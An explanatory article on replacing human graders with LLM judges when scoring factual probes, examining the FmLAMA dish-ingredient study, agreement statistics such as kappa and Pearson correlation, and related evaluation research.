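# Using a large language model to grade factual probing answers in place of human judges

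## What does grading a factual probe involve, and why is exact matching not enough?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Training encodes many facts in its numerical weights, such as capitals, birthplaces and the ingredients of dishes. Factual probing tests which facts a model has encoded by having it complete or answer short factual prompts. Grading a probe means comparing the model's answer (the candidate answer) with the answer or answers that a dataset lists as correct (the reference label). For years a simple text-comparison program did this, and human graders were the expensive alternative. Researchers now often use a second language model, called an LLM judge.

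Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, built FmLAMA, a dataset of dishes and their ingredients taken from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Its reference label for Kung Pao chicken has four items: peanut, Sichuan pepper, Shaoxing wine and chicken meat. A probe puts the dish's name into a template such as "[X] is a dish made with [Y]" and ranks possible ingredients by the probability the model assigns to each. A sample screen from the study's grading website shows four predictions for this dish: chicken, chili, meat and shrimp. None of those strings is in the reference label, so exact matching gives the model zero out of four. On the sample screen, however, two of them receive passing grades. "Chicken" can replace chicken meat, and "chili" is a common ingredient that the label omits. "Meat" is graded "maybe" and "shrimp" is graded "no".

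### From single words to free answers

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced this form of factual probing in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), with a test called LAMA. They wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned it into a fill-in-the-blank or "cloze" sentence, such as "Dante was born in ___". They count a model as knowing the fact if it predicts the missing object. For each fact, precision at k is 1 if the listed object is among the model's k most probable words and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over many facts. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) states the underlying assumption that a higher score means the model has more knowledge.

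LAMA kept grading simple by using only objects that fit in a single token (a word or piece of a word) and having every model choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens. Even so, some sample outputs that Petroni and colleagues printed for BERT-large, a 2018 Google model, look more like grading errors than gaps in knowledge. When asked what an English bulldog is a subclass of, the model ranked "dogs" above the listed answer, "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" above "Labor". Both answers are marked wrong at k = 1, where only the top-ranked answer counts.

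Later models give free-form answers of varying length, which are harder to compare with the correct answer. Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors* that a model may continue "The capital of France is" with "a city of contrasts". This is good English, but it doesn't show whether the model can name the capital.

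### String rules and where they break

Two rules have dominated automatic grading, and Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define both. Under exact match, a candidate answer is correct if and only if it is a member of the set of reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × (shared tokens) ÷ (tokens in the reference + tokens in the candidate)

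If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts. Programs usually lower-case the text and strip punctuation and articles before applying exact matching or F1. If the reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain", they share one token and have three in total, so F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The question was about the weather of Southern California, so "rain" is wrong but still gets a fairly high score.

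More often the rules are too strict, and they fail in at least three ways that matter for factual probes.

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses another name for the same thing. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example of "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". Exact match scores this pair 0, and token F1 scores it 0.33 because only the surname matches. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) lists related causes of failure, including paraphrase, word order, level of detail and the format of dates and numbers.

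Some prompts have several correct answers. If the prompt is "Germany shares a border with" and the reference is Switzerland, a model that answers "Poland" is correct, but both rules score it 0. Full credit for the Swiss fact would also be wrong because, as Ammar Khodja and colleagues note, the answer "Poland" does not show whether the model also knows about Switzerland. LAMA removed the other objects listed in its dataset from the ranking before scoring, but this does not help when a correct answer is missing from the list. BERT-large put the listed object first for 74.5% of facts in one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and for 24.3% in many-to-many relations. Some of that gap may come from facts the model does not know and some from grading, but the score does not show how much comes from each.

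Exact matching can reject a correct answer when the reference label is incomplete. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, soy sauce chicken may have only "chicken meat" as its listed ingredient, so any string rule would mark the answer "soy sauce" wrong. The problem is probably not rare in this dataset, since 18,546 of its 33,600 dish entries (about 55%) list a single ingredient.

Exact matching rejects many correct answers. When Bulian and colleagues had people compare reference and candidate answers that did not match exactly, the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Kamalloo and colleagues regraded answers to 301 questions by hand, and the accuracy of OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4%. Across the 12 systems they tested, half of the wrongly rejected answers meant the same as a reference answer, and another fifth came from questions with a list of possible answers.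 *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) sampled 25 predictions that had been marked wrong and found that 20 were right, of which 13 restated a listed answer and 7 were answers the annotators had missed.

Listing more references helps up to a point. Token F1 agrees more closely with human judgement as references are added, but they cost money, and the full set of correct answers may be very large. Writing the references as search patterns that allow for spelling variants also helps, but a pattern for "chicken meat" still can't match a different answer such as "soy sauce". On an older question set with such patterns, Kamalloo and colleagues found that matching underestimated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points compared with human grading.

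### Three kinds of grader, two kinds of question

A string rule takes very little compute and always returns the same verdict for the same answer, but it doesn't draw on any knowledge of food, geography or anything else. Human graders have that knowledge or can look it up, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two graders reached different verdicts on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly on questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or asked for a list, as a question about ingredients does.

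To grade an answer with an LLM judge, a program inserts the question, the candidate answer and usually the reference label into a fixed prompt, asks the judge for a verdict, and extracts that verdict from the reply. The last step can fail. In *Evaluating LLM Judgment on Latvian and Lithuanian Short Answer Matching*, Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025) told their judges to begin with "True" or "False". One small model, EuroLLM 9B, gave no readable verdict on 2,845 of 3,012 Latvian items, but that number fell to 4 once the prompt included worked examples.

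The judge's task matters at least as much as which model does the judging. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define this task formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let Q be the question, R the tested model's response, a the reference answer, and A(Q) the set of all correct answers to Q.

- In reference-free judging, the judge sees Q and R and must decide whether R is a member of A(Q).
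- In answer matching, the judge sees Q, R and a, and must decide whether R is equivalent to a in the context of Q.

(They keep the popular phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for reference-free judging, though other authors use it for both.)

Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than judging it from scratch, which can take nearly as much knowledge as producing one. A judge can see that 0.5–1.4 m and 50–140 cm are the same length without knowing anything about sea levels. But matching is sometimes harder. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking a drawing for a loop is simple, while checking whether it has the same structure as a reference drawing can be a hard computational problem.

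Matching an answer to a reference and judging whether it is correct can also give different verdicts, even if the judge makes no mistakes. If the reference is correct, any equivalent answer is correct too. But a correct answer is certain to match the reference only if the question has a single correct answer, however it is worded. Chandak and colleagues therefore kept only questions that their human graders considered specific and uniquely answerable, and they warn that their results do not cover questions with several correct answers. If the reference is wrong, even a perfect matcher accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. One dataset gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so answer matching would reject "Mestizos", which Kamalloo and colleagues give as the right answer.

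Grading instructions often mix the two tasks. Kamalloo and colleagues used a prompt that gave the judge a question about Beijing's former name, the reference "Peking" and the candidate "Jicheng", followed by "Is candidate correct?" Jicheng is a different former name, so it belongs to A(Q) but is not a rewording of "Peking", and the judge has to infer which task to do. Their human graders did not know which answers were references and could search the web, so they were doing reference-free judging. FmLAMA's rules for accepting an ingredient also combine both tasks. They cover listed ingredients, substitutes for them, and traditional ingredients missing from the label. For the missing ingredients, the judge can rely only on its own knowledge of the dish.

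### How to measure agreement between graders

Whether a judge can replace people depends on how well their verdicts agree, and the answer varies a good deal with the measure of agreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which judge and human give the same verdict. Chandak and colleagues describe two ways it can overstate a judge's ability. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect human grader 70% of the time. And a judge that can grade only 60% of the answers, and flips a coin for the rest, reaches 80%.

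Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human graders in the 2023 study agreed on 86.4% of answers with a kappa of 0.728, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.50.

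Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate Pe. If the human passes a share p of the answers and the judge a share q, Cohen's kappa uses pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Scott's pi first averages the two pass rates, m = (p + q) ÷ 2, and uses m² + (1 − m)². Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two graders. For the judge that passes everything, with p = 0.7 and q = 1, Cohen's kappa is 0 and Scott's pi is −0.18. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because Cohen's kappa can be higher when the judge's pass rate differs from the human's. For example, if the two graders agree on 80% of the answers and each passes half, both measures are 0.60. If they still agree on 80% but the human passes 40% and the judge 60%, Cohen's kappa rises to 0.62, while pi stays at 0.60.

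A false acceptance is an answer that the judge passes and people reject, and a false rejection is the reverse. Too many false acceptances make the tested model look more knowledgeable than it is.

Pearson correlation answers a different question. It takes two series of scores, for instance the average grade for each cuisine from a human and from a judge, and measures how closely they follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from −1 to 1. A judge that scores every cuisine exactly ten points too high still has a correlation of 1. So can a judge that is right about the averages and wrong about the answers. In this invented example, a human and a judge each grade four predicted ingredients, a to d, for three dishes:

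| Dish | Human passes | Judge passes | Human score | Judge score | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 25% | 25% | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | a, b | b, c | 50% | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | a, b, c | b, c, d | 75% | 75% | 2 of 4 |

The scores are identical because three false acceptances and three false rejections cancel out, so the correlation is 1. But the graders agree on only 6 of the 12 answers. Each passes half of them, so the agreement expected by chance is also 0.5 and kappa is 0.

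Something similar but milder happened in practice. When Kamalloo and colleagues had InstructGPT grade its own answers against the references, its measured accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 71.4% when people graded them. The gap is under six points, but at least 43 of the 301 verdicts were wrong, about one in seven. The judge passed at least 30 of the 86 answers that people rejected, and given the two totals, it must also have rejected at least 13 that people passed.

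## How closely did GPT-4o reproduce human grading in the study of food knowledge?

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave high scores for broadly the same countries as human graders did, but its scores were usually lower. In the FmLAMA study, published at the NAACL computational linguistics conference in April 2025, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and human evaluators grade the ingredients that a language model predicted for dishes from 14 countries. The two sets of country averages have a Pearson correlation of 0.88. GPT-4o's average is below the human one in 11 of the 14 countries, and the gap averages 4.7 points out of 100. The study does not report how often GPT-4o and a person gave the same verdict on the same ingredient. How strongly the correlation supports using GPT-4o in place of human graders therefore depends on what the graders had to decide and how the averages were produced.

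### Where the dishes and predictions come from

Zhou and colleagues collected every item that Wikidata classes as a dish, directly or through a chain of categories. For example, blanquette de veau is a kind of stew, which is a kind of dish. They took the country from the dish's recorded origin or from its cuisine, and dropped dishes with more than one country of origin. The ingredients are those that Wikidata's volunteers have entered under the property "has part(s)".

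The 33,600 entries cover 128 countries and 250 languages, but a dish is counted once for each language in which it has an entry. Beef bourguignon, for example, has separate English, Korean, Chinese and Spanish entries. Even English, the language with the most entries, has only 2,804. For the main experiment, the researchers chose 14 countries that ranked in the top 30 by number of dishes in all six prompt languages. That left 1,549 dishes with English entries, including 285 from the United States but only 21 each from Iran and Greece.

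Entries list an average of 2.04 ingredients, with 55% listing one and 19% listing two. This affects the grading because the number of listed ingredients determines how many of the model's predictions graders check.

The tested model does not write its answer freely. It ranks a closed set of candidates, made up of every ingredient label in the part of the dataset under test. For models that fill in blanks, such as BERT, a program puts as many blanks into the sentence as the candidate has tokens. It then averages the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate's tokens in those positions:

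P(candidate) = (1 ÷ d) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d)

Here d is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability of the first token in the first blank, and so on. If a model gave the two tokens of "chicken meat" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 (invented numbers), the candidate would score 0.20. The program sorts the candidates by this score.

A closed set makes the judge's work easier because every prediction is a short noun phrase. The judge does not have to find the answer in a paragraph, and fluent or confident writing cannot sway it. But any odd label in Wikidata can turn up as a prediction. In an earlier version of the study, "hot stone" was among the ten ingredients that a multilingual BERT model predicted most often in Korean. Since candidates come only from the dataset, Wikidata must record a hot stone as part of some dish. "Drinking water" and "pork floss" were on the same list. The English list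 had "vegetable oil", "olive oil" and "extra virgin olive oil" as three separate ingredients, and the dataset lists fenugreek under its botanical name, *Trigonella foenum-graecum*.

Kung Pao chicken is a small example of this. "Chicken", "chicken meat" and "meat" are separate candidates, so a model that ranks "chicken" first may simply have picked a different label from the one a volunteer entered.

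### The two automatic scores

Zhou and colleagues used two automatic scores before turning to graders. One, mean average precision (mAP), counts only exact matches. It is based on precision at rank k, the share of the model's k highest-ranked candidates that are in the reference label. A dish's average precision is the sum of the precision values at each rank where a listed ingredient appears, divided by the number of listed ingredients. mAP is the mean of these scores over all dishes.

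Suppose a model ranked the four listed ingredients of Kung Pao chicken 5th, 10th, 20th and 40th. Precision at those ranks would be 1/5, 2/10, 3/20 and 4/40, and average precision would be (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10) ÷ 4, or about 0.16. So mAP gives some credit for listed ingredients further down the ranking, but none for an unlisted ingredient, however sensible.

Mean word similarity (mWS) is more lenient. It uses word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. For each listed ingredient, a program finds the most similar of the model's top predictions and records how close the two vectors are. These values are averaged over ingredients and then over dishes. "Chicken" rightly gets credit against "chicken meat", but wrong ingredients also get a lot of credit because food words tend to occur in similar contexts. With vectors from BERT, the overall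 scores of eight models ranged only from 0.67 to 0.79.

Chili belongs in Kung Pao chicken, but the reference label omits it, and neither score can correct for that omission. The researchers needed a grader with some knowledge of food to catch such cases.

### The Manual Evaluation Score

The Manual Evaluation Score (MES) takes the model's top l predictions for a dish, where l is the number of ingredients in the reference label. The score for one dish is the share of these predictions that the evaluator accepts:

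S = (1 ÷ l) × [M(prediction 1) + … + M(prediction l)]

M is 1 if the evaluator accepts the prediction and 0 otherwise. MES is the average of S over a group of dishes, such as all those from Japan. An evaluator can mark a prediction "Correct" on any of three grounds:

- direct match, if the ingredient is in the Wikidata reference label;
- substitutability, if it can replace an ingredient in the label during cooking;
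- missing traditional ingredient, if it is traditionally or commonly used in the dish but the label leaves it out.

"Maybe" means the ingredient could go into some variations of the dish, but its use is uncommon or ambiguous. "Incorrect" means cooks rarely or never use it in the dish. M is 1 only for a prediction that meets one of the three grounds, so "Maybe" scores the same as "Incorrect".

On the sample screen for Kung Pao chicken, "chicken" gets 1 point for substitutability, "chili" gets 1 point as a missing traditional ingredient, and "meat" and "shrimp" get 0. The dish therefore scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, compared with 0 under exact matching.

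Each verdict on Kung Pao chicken is worth a quarter of the dish's score. An evaluator who accepted "meat" for "chicken meat" would give the dish 0.75. If a dish's label listed only one ingredient, the evaluator would judge a single prediction, and the dish would score either 0 or 1. Because MES weights all dishes equally, that verdict would count four times as much as a verdict on Kung Pao chicken.

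Accepting missing traditional ingredients corrects for incomplete labels, but it also makes it easier to raise MES by guessing. Many savoury dishes contain salt and onion, so a model that predicted them for every dish would probably pass fairly often while knowing little about any particular dish. The researchers used mAP to test a baseline that always predicts the ten most common ingredients. For Italian dishes, it scored 18.1%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller BERT model and 29.6% for Meta's Llama3. But they graded only Llama3's predictions by hand, so it is unknown how close the baseline would have come to Llama3's MES.

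### What GPT-4o and the human evaluators saw

The judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its instructions describe it as a professional evaluator and list the three verdicts and the three grounds for "Correct". GPT-4o receives the name of a dish, the Wikidata label and the list of predictions, and returns a verdict and a reason for each prediction in a fixed, machine-readable format. The instructions include one worked example, but its sample output does not match its input.

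Zhou and colleagues recruited the human evaluators through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Each country had three evaluators who were familiar with its cuisine. They graded on a website and followed almost the same rules as GPT-4o, but they had more information. The sample screen shows a picture of the dish and its Chinese name beside the English one. The guidelines encouraged evaluators to search for a recipe if they did not know the dish, and asked them not to ask ChatGPT or another AI model the question.

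These differences hardly matter when an answer directly matches the label, but they could matter a lot when the label is missing a traditional ingredient, because a person could check a recipe while GPT-4o had to rely on the knowledge encoded in its weights. Some of the disagreement between the two may reflect this unequal access to information more than differences in judgement.

The time people spent gives some idea of how much checking they did. The last column of the table below shows the average time per dish.

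| Country | Dishes | Agreement among the three evaluators (Fleiss' kappa) | Average time, minutes | Seconds per dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285 | 0.48 | 104.25 | 22 |
| Italy | 215 | 0.60 | 74.93 | 21 |
| Japan | 186 | 0.64 | 49.25 | 16 |
| France | 175 | 0.63 | 71.83 | 25 |
| India | 132 | 0.58 | 40.25 | 18 |
| Turkey | 98 | 0.78 | 32.05 | 20 |
| China | 97 | 0.59 | 48.50 | 30 |
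| Spain | 95 | 0.57 | 41.50 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 83 | 0.46 | 30.33 | 22 |
| Mexico | 57 | 0.44 | 22.25 | 23 |
| Germany | 57 | 0.69 | 20.03 | 21 |
| Russia | 27 | 0.51 | 26.50 | 59 |
| Iran | 21 | 0.61 | 13.33 | 38 |
| Greece | 21 | 0.35 | 11.30 | 32 |

Across all 14 countries, the human judges spent an average of about 23 seconds per dish. That is enough time to read a short label and grade two predictions, but it leaves little time to look up recipes. Their grades are therefore mostly quick judgements by people who know the cuisine, which is a reasonable standard but less thorough than a researched answer.

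Human grading was also fairly cheap. The times in the table add up to about 29 hours for all three evaluators, or roughly £264 at the stated rate, before any platform fees. Zhou and colleagues say they had humans grade only the best-performing model because of cost. At the same rate, grading all eight models would have cost about £2,100.

Kappa averages 0.57 and ranges from 0.35 for Greece to 0.78 for Turkey. If evaluators could only pass or fail a prediction and passed half of them, a kappa of 0.57 would mean that two evaluators agreed on about 79% of predictions. On the same assumptions, agreement would be about 68% for Greece and 89% for Turkey.

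The American, British and Mexican groups all have a lower kappa than the Iranian one, so disagreement is not confined to cuisines with few dishes in the dataset. This may be because many of their dishes have no standard recipe. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that, outside the best-known dishes, recipes vary with the cook and with personal taste. Whether an ingredient is "commonly used" or only "uncommon" may then have no settled answer, and a judge that disagrees with one evaluator may agree with another.

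### How much a correlation of 0.88 can tell

The correlation of 0.88 compares 14 pairs of scores, one pair for each country. Recalculating it from the published averages gives about 0.89. Because the sample is small, the usual approximation gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.66 to 0.96, so the link between the two sets of scores is real but its strength is rather uncertain.

The calculation also gives every country the same weight, so the 21 Greek dishes count for as much as the 285 American ones. Changing the verdict on a single one-ingredient Greek dish moves the country's score by 4.8 points, about as much as the average gap between GPT-4o and people. Russia has the widest gap, with GPT-4o 13.4 points below the human evaluators. Because Russia has only 27 dishes, that gap equals the full value of fewer than four of them.

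GPT-4o's scores could correlate highly with people's and still be too strict everywhere, and they do lean that way, by 11 to 3. If GPT-4o were equally likely to score above or below people, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time, which is fair but not strong evidence of strictness. The "Maybe" verdict is one possible cause. If GPT-4o chooses "Maybe" in doubtful cases where people settle for "Correct", its scores will be lower even when both agree about the dish. Counting the "Maybe" verdicts from GPT-4o and from people would test this.

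GPT-4o's strictness relative to human graders varies by country. Its scores are 13.4 points below theirs for Russia, but no lower than theirs in three other countries, so a researcher can't correct for the difference by adding the same number of points to every score. This is a problem for a study of cultural bias, which compares how well a model knows the food of different countries. The gap for Russia is almost nine points larger than average, and a reader could easily mistake that difference for weaker knowledge of Russian food on Llama3's part.

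The averages put a lower limit on how often GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed on individual verdicts, but no useful upper limit. For Russia, they must have differed on at least 13.4% of verdicts, if each dish has equal weight. They may have differed on many more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

In a study of a different task, an LLM judge ranked methods almost as humans did but often disagreed with them on individual comparisons. *RECIPE* (2026), a paper about planning the next steps of a task from instructional videos, compared the judge with 13 human raters on the output of five methods. The judge's ranking of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, which means that the two differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. On individual comparisons, the judge and the raters agreed 70.9% of the time. Treating scores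 within one point of each other as ties raised this to 82.4%.

Some of the agreement on food probably required no knowledge of food. Both GPT-4o and the evaluators could see the reference label, and any prediction that appears in that label is a direct match, which a string rule could grade just as well. Any competent grader will give high scores to countries where Llama3 gets many direct matches, and this alone raises the correlation. A harder test would exclude the direct matches, as Bulian and colleagues did.

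The earlier version of the study shows how little a high correlation can require. Four of the authors graded predictions by two models, mBERT and mT5, for 372 dishes from the United States and China. That gave four average scores, which happened to have a correlation of 0.88 with mAP as well:

| Model and country | mAP | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, United States | 10.7% | 33.6% |
| mBERT, China | 8.4% | 25.2% |
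| mT5, United States | 14.7% | 37.6% |
| mT5, China | 9.4% | 32.2% |

Four data points are far too few to establish much. Also, the human scores are 2.5 to 3.5 times as high as mAP, so this correlation wouldn't justify replacing human graders with exact matching. The same correlation can't show that GPT-4o is an adequate substitute either, although its scores are much closer to the human ones.

All the graded predictions came from Llama3, so the correlation covers only differences between countries for one model. Researchers more often want to know which of two models is better, and the study provides no evidence on whether GPT-4o would rank models as people do. Llama3 was also the strongest model by the automatic scores. A weaker model would make more wrong predictions, giving the judge more chances to accept wrong ones. InstructGPT accepted many wrong answers when Kamalloo and colleagues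 had it grade its own.

A judge cannot be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other, so the human evaluators' mean kappa of 0.57 is a useful baseline. The study has no matching figure for GPT-4o. A kappa of 0.55 with a typical evaluator would make GPT-4o about as good as another person hired from Prolific, while 0.30 would make it clearly worse. Either value could occur alongside a correlation of 0.88 between country averages.

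Comparing GPT-4o with each evaluator separately, and then each evaluator with the other two, would show how closely it reproduced human grading. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to judges of software-engineering text, such as code summaries. Studies in that field often measure a judge's agreement with a single pooled human label. When compared with a held-out human rater instead, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline overall on all three benchmarks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter. Judges that pass it must also have an average kappa with people close to the 0.801 that people reach with each other. Under that approach, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.88 would only qualify it for the second test.

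### Later work on food and nutrition

No one seems to have published a repeat of the FmLAMA grading with a newer judge, so the result describes a model from 2024. A current model could grade more like people do, or differ from them in other ways. A few later studies of food and nutrition address parts of the question.

*CulturalMenuBench* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by testing culinary reasoning with questions that have objective answers, which a program can score. Five annotators with different culinary backgrounds answered 350 of the questions and got between 86.0% and 87.4% right. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 81.4%. The annotators' pairwise agreement was 0.946, which suggests that much of the disagreement in FmLAMA comes from asking what "can replace" an ingredient or is "commonly used" in a dish, rather than from food as a subject.

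Kvapil and Fajčík (2025), in *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, did compare individual model verdicts with human ones. Annotators looked for each ingredient of 20 recipes generated by the model Mixtral in 18 online recipes for the same dish. They marked the ingredient as present, present in a slightly different form, absent, or mentioned only in the cooking steps. Two annotators chose the same option 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

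The best combination of models, in which Llama 3.1 8B extracted the ingredient list from the web page and Gemma 2 9B compared the ingredients, agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The gap with human performance is probably larger than the seven points this suggests, because the models had three options instead of four and, where two people had annotated a page, got credit for agreeing with either. Agreement also depended heavily on which model compared the ingredients. When Llama 3.1 8B did both steps, agreement fell to 35.5%, slightly less than the share of annotations marked "Found", so a program that always answered "Found" would have done about as well.

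This task is close to pure answer matching, since the grader only has to find an ingredient in a written list. FmLAMA's graders also had to decide what belongs in a dish. Human graders agreed more on this task (kappa 0.77) than on FmLAMA's (0.57), which is consistent with matching being easier to agree on, though the two studies calculated kappa differently and on different material.

*IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of FmLAMA's judge, GPT-4o, on harder material. Nutritionists wrote the dataset's 911 questions and answers about Indonesian patients' nutrition from clinical reports. GPT-4o-mini graded models' answers from 1 to 5, and a dietitian and two nutritionists regraded a sample of 50. The study measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On factual accuracy, agreement between the judge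 and the experts was 0.705, compared with 0.780 between experts. On completeness, the figures were 0.623 and 0.752. On clinical safety, the judge's agreement with the experts was only 0.133, but the experts hardly agreed with each other either (0.160), so their grades were not a stable standard for assessing the judge.

In 5 of the 50 answers, individual experts found unsupported content that the judge had not labelled as such, a failure that average scores would have hidden. One of these answers described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record contained no weight history. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 5 for safety. It had compared the answer with the reference, which did not indicate that the patient's earlier weights were missing.

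## On what kinds of factual question do LLM judges agree with people?

When a question has one correct answer and the prompt includes it, recent LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Agreement is somewhat lower when the answer is a list, and much lower when the judge has no reference answer. It is also much lower on some tasks where people disagree with each other. FmLAMA's correlation of 0.88 is calculated only from country averages, so the best evidence on individual verdicts comes from other factual questions.

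### Questions with one correct answer

In 2024, only a few large models came close to human graders, even on simple trivia. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that lists accepted short answers to each question. Thirteen judges (eleven language models and two string-matching rules) compared the models' answers with those lists. The best judges, Meta's Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, had a Scott's pi of 0.88 with human verdicts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had 0.87. Human graders had 0.96, which slightly overstates how well people agree because each of the three graders was compared with a majority vote that included their own.

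Percentage agreement made the weaker judges look much better than they were. Llama-3 8B matched people on more than 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Even judges with high percentage agreement sometimes gave a model a score that differed from the human score by 10 to 20 points. Some also made mistakes that a person would rarely make, such as accepting "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, or rejecting an answer copied word for word from the reference.

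Ranking the nine models was much easier than grading individual answers. One string rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, had a pi of only 0.64, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. A researcher who only wants to know which model is better may therefore not need a very good judge. But factual probing is also used to find out which facts a model holds, and that requires correct verdicts on individual answers.

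By July 2025, much smaller models could do this work. Chandak and colleagues first tested judges on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers can be checked by a rule-based program instead of human graders. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, reached a pi of 0.97 when its prompt included the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (numerical weights) and is almost 400 times as large, reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. Including the reference answer therefore mattered far more than the size of the model.

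They then tested questions with answers in words, from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Both are normally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the options and had four models answer freely. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses on each benchmark against the reference answer, using web search and calculators. The graders spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA question, which had four responses. FmLAMA's evaluators, by comparison, spent about 23 seconds per dish.

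Filtering for specific questions with a single correct answer left 493 of 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3 and recent Llama models agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two human graders agreed with each other, provided the models had the reference answer. Qwen3 4B came close to this level of agreement.

This selection probably raised agreement, since it removed many of the questions that people would argue about. It also left far fewer questions on law, psychology and history. Because the people and the judges compared answers with the same references, their agreement shows that a model can match answers to references well, but not that the references are true.

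Without the reference, judges did worse on both benchmarks, and over 80% of the errors that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made were false acceptances.

### A closer look at 400 short answers

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, August 2026) reports agreement on short answers in more detail. The judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded answers against references. To check it, two people graded 400 of the same answers without seeing its grades. The sample had 80 answers from each of five datasets, and the judge had marked half of these answers correct and half incorrect. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders.

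| Dataset | Kind of question | Person 1 and person 2 | Judge and person 1 | Judge and person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short facts | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenR1-Math | Mathematics | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BigMath | Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA | Facts that need several steps | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| All 400 answers | | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

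Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with each person at least as well as the two people agree with each other. This is true of the first person but not the second, whose agreement with the judge is 0.93, compared with 0.95 between the two people.

The percentages behind these kappas show that the two people disagreed on 10 of the 400 answers, the judge and the first person on 5, and the judge and the second person on 15. Every verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", so whenever the people disagreed, the judge had to side with one of them. The three counts are only possible if the judge sided with the first person all ten times and contradicted both people on five other answers, just over 1% of the total.

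Six of the ten disagreements between the two people came from HotpotQA, and the researchers suggest that ambiguous reference answers caused them. The two people never disagreed on SimpleQA, whose creators had asked for questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time.

The even split between accepted and rejected answers in the sample makes these kappas higher than they might be in ordinary use. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which produced the sampled answers, each got 93% of the full HotpotQA set right. On the sample, the judge and the second person differed on 7 of 80 HotpotQA answers. If they differed at the same rate on accepted and rejected answers, their percentage agreement on the full set would still be about 91%, but kappa would fall from 0.82 to about 0.55. This is because two graders agree more often by chance when nearly all answers pass, so the same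 number of disagreements lowers kappa more.

### Lists of answers

Chandak and colleagues' results do not cover questions with several correct answers, such as those in FmLAMA. They write that a dataset of such questions would have to list as many distinct valid answers as possible, or matching may give the wrong verdict.

The closest parallel to its ingredient lists is a benchmark from October 2026. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, collected 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the films that won a certain award between two dates. Their grading has three steps:

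1. A program splits the model's answer and the reference into separate items.
2. It pairs the items one to one, choosing the pairing with the most shared words overall. Any item left without a partner counts as wrong.
3. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether the two items in each pair mean the same.

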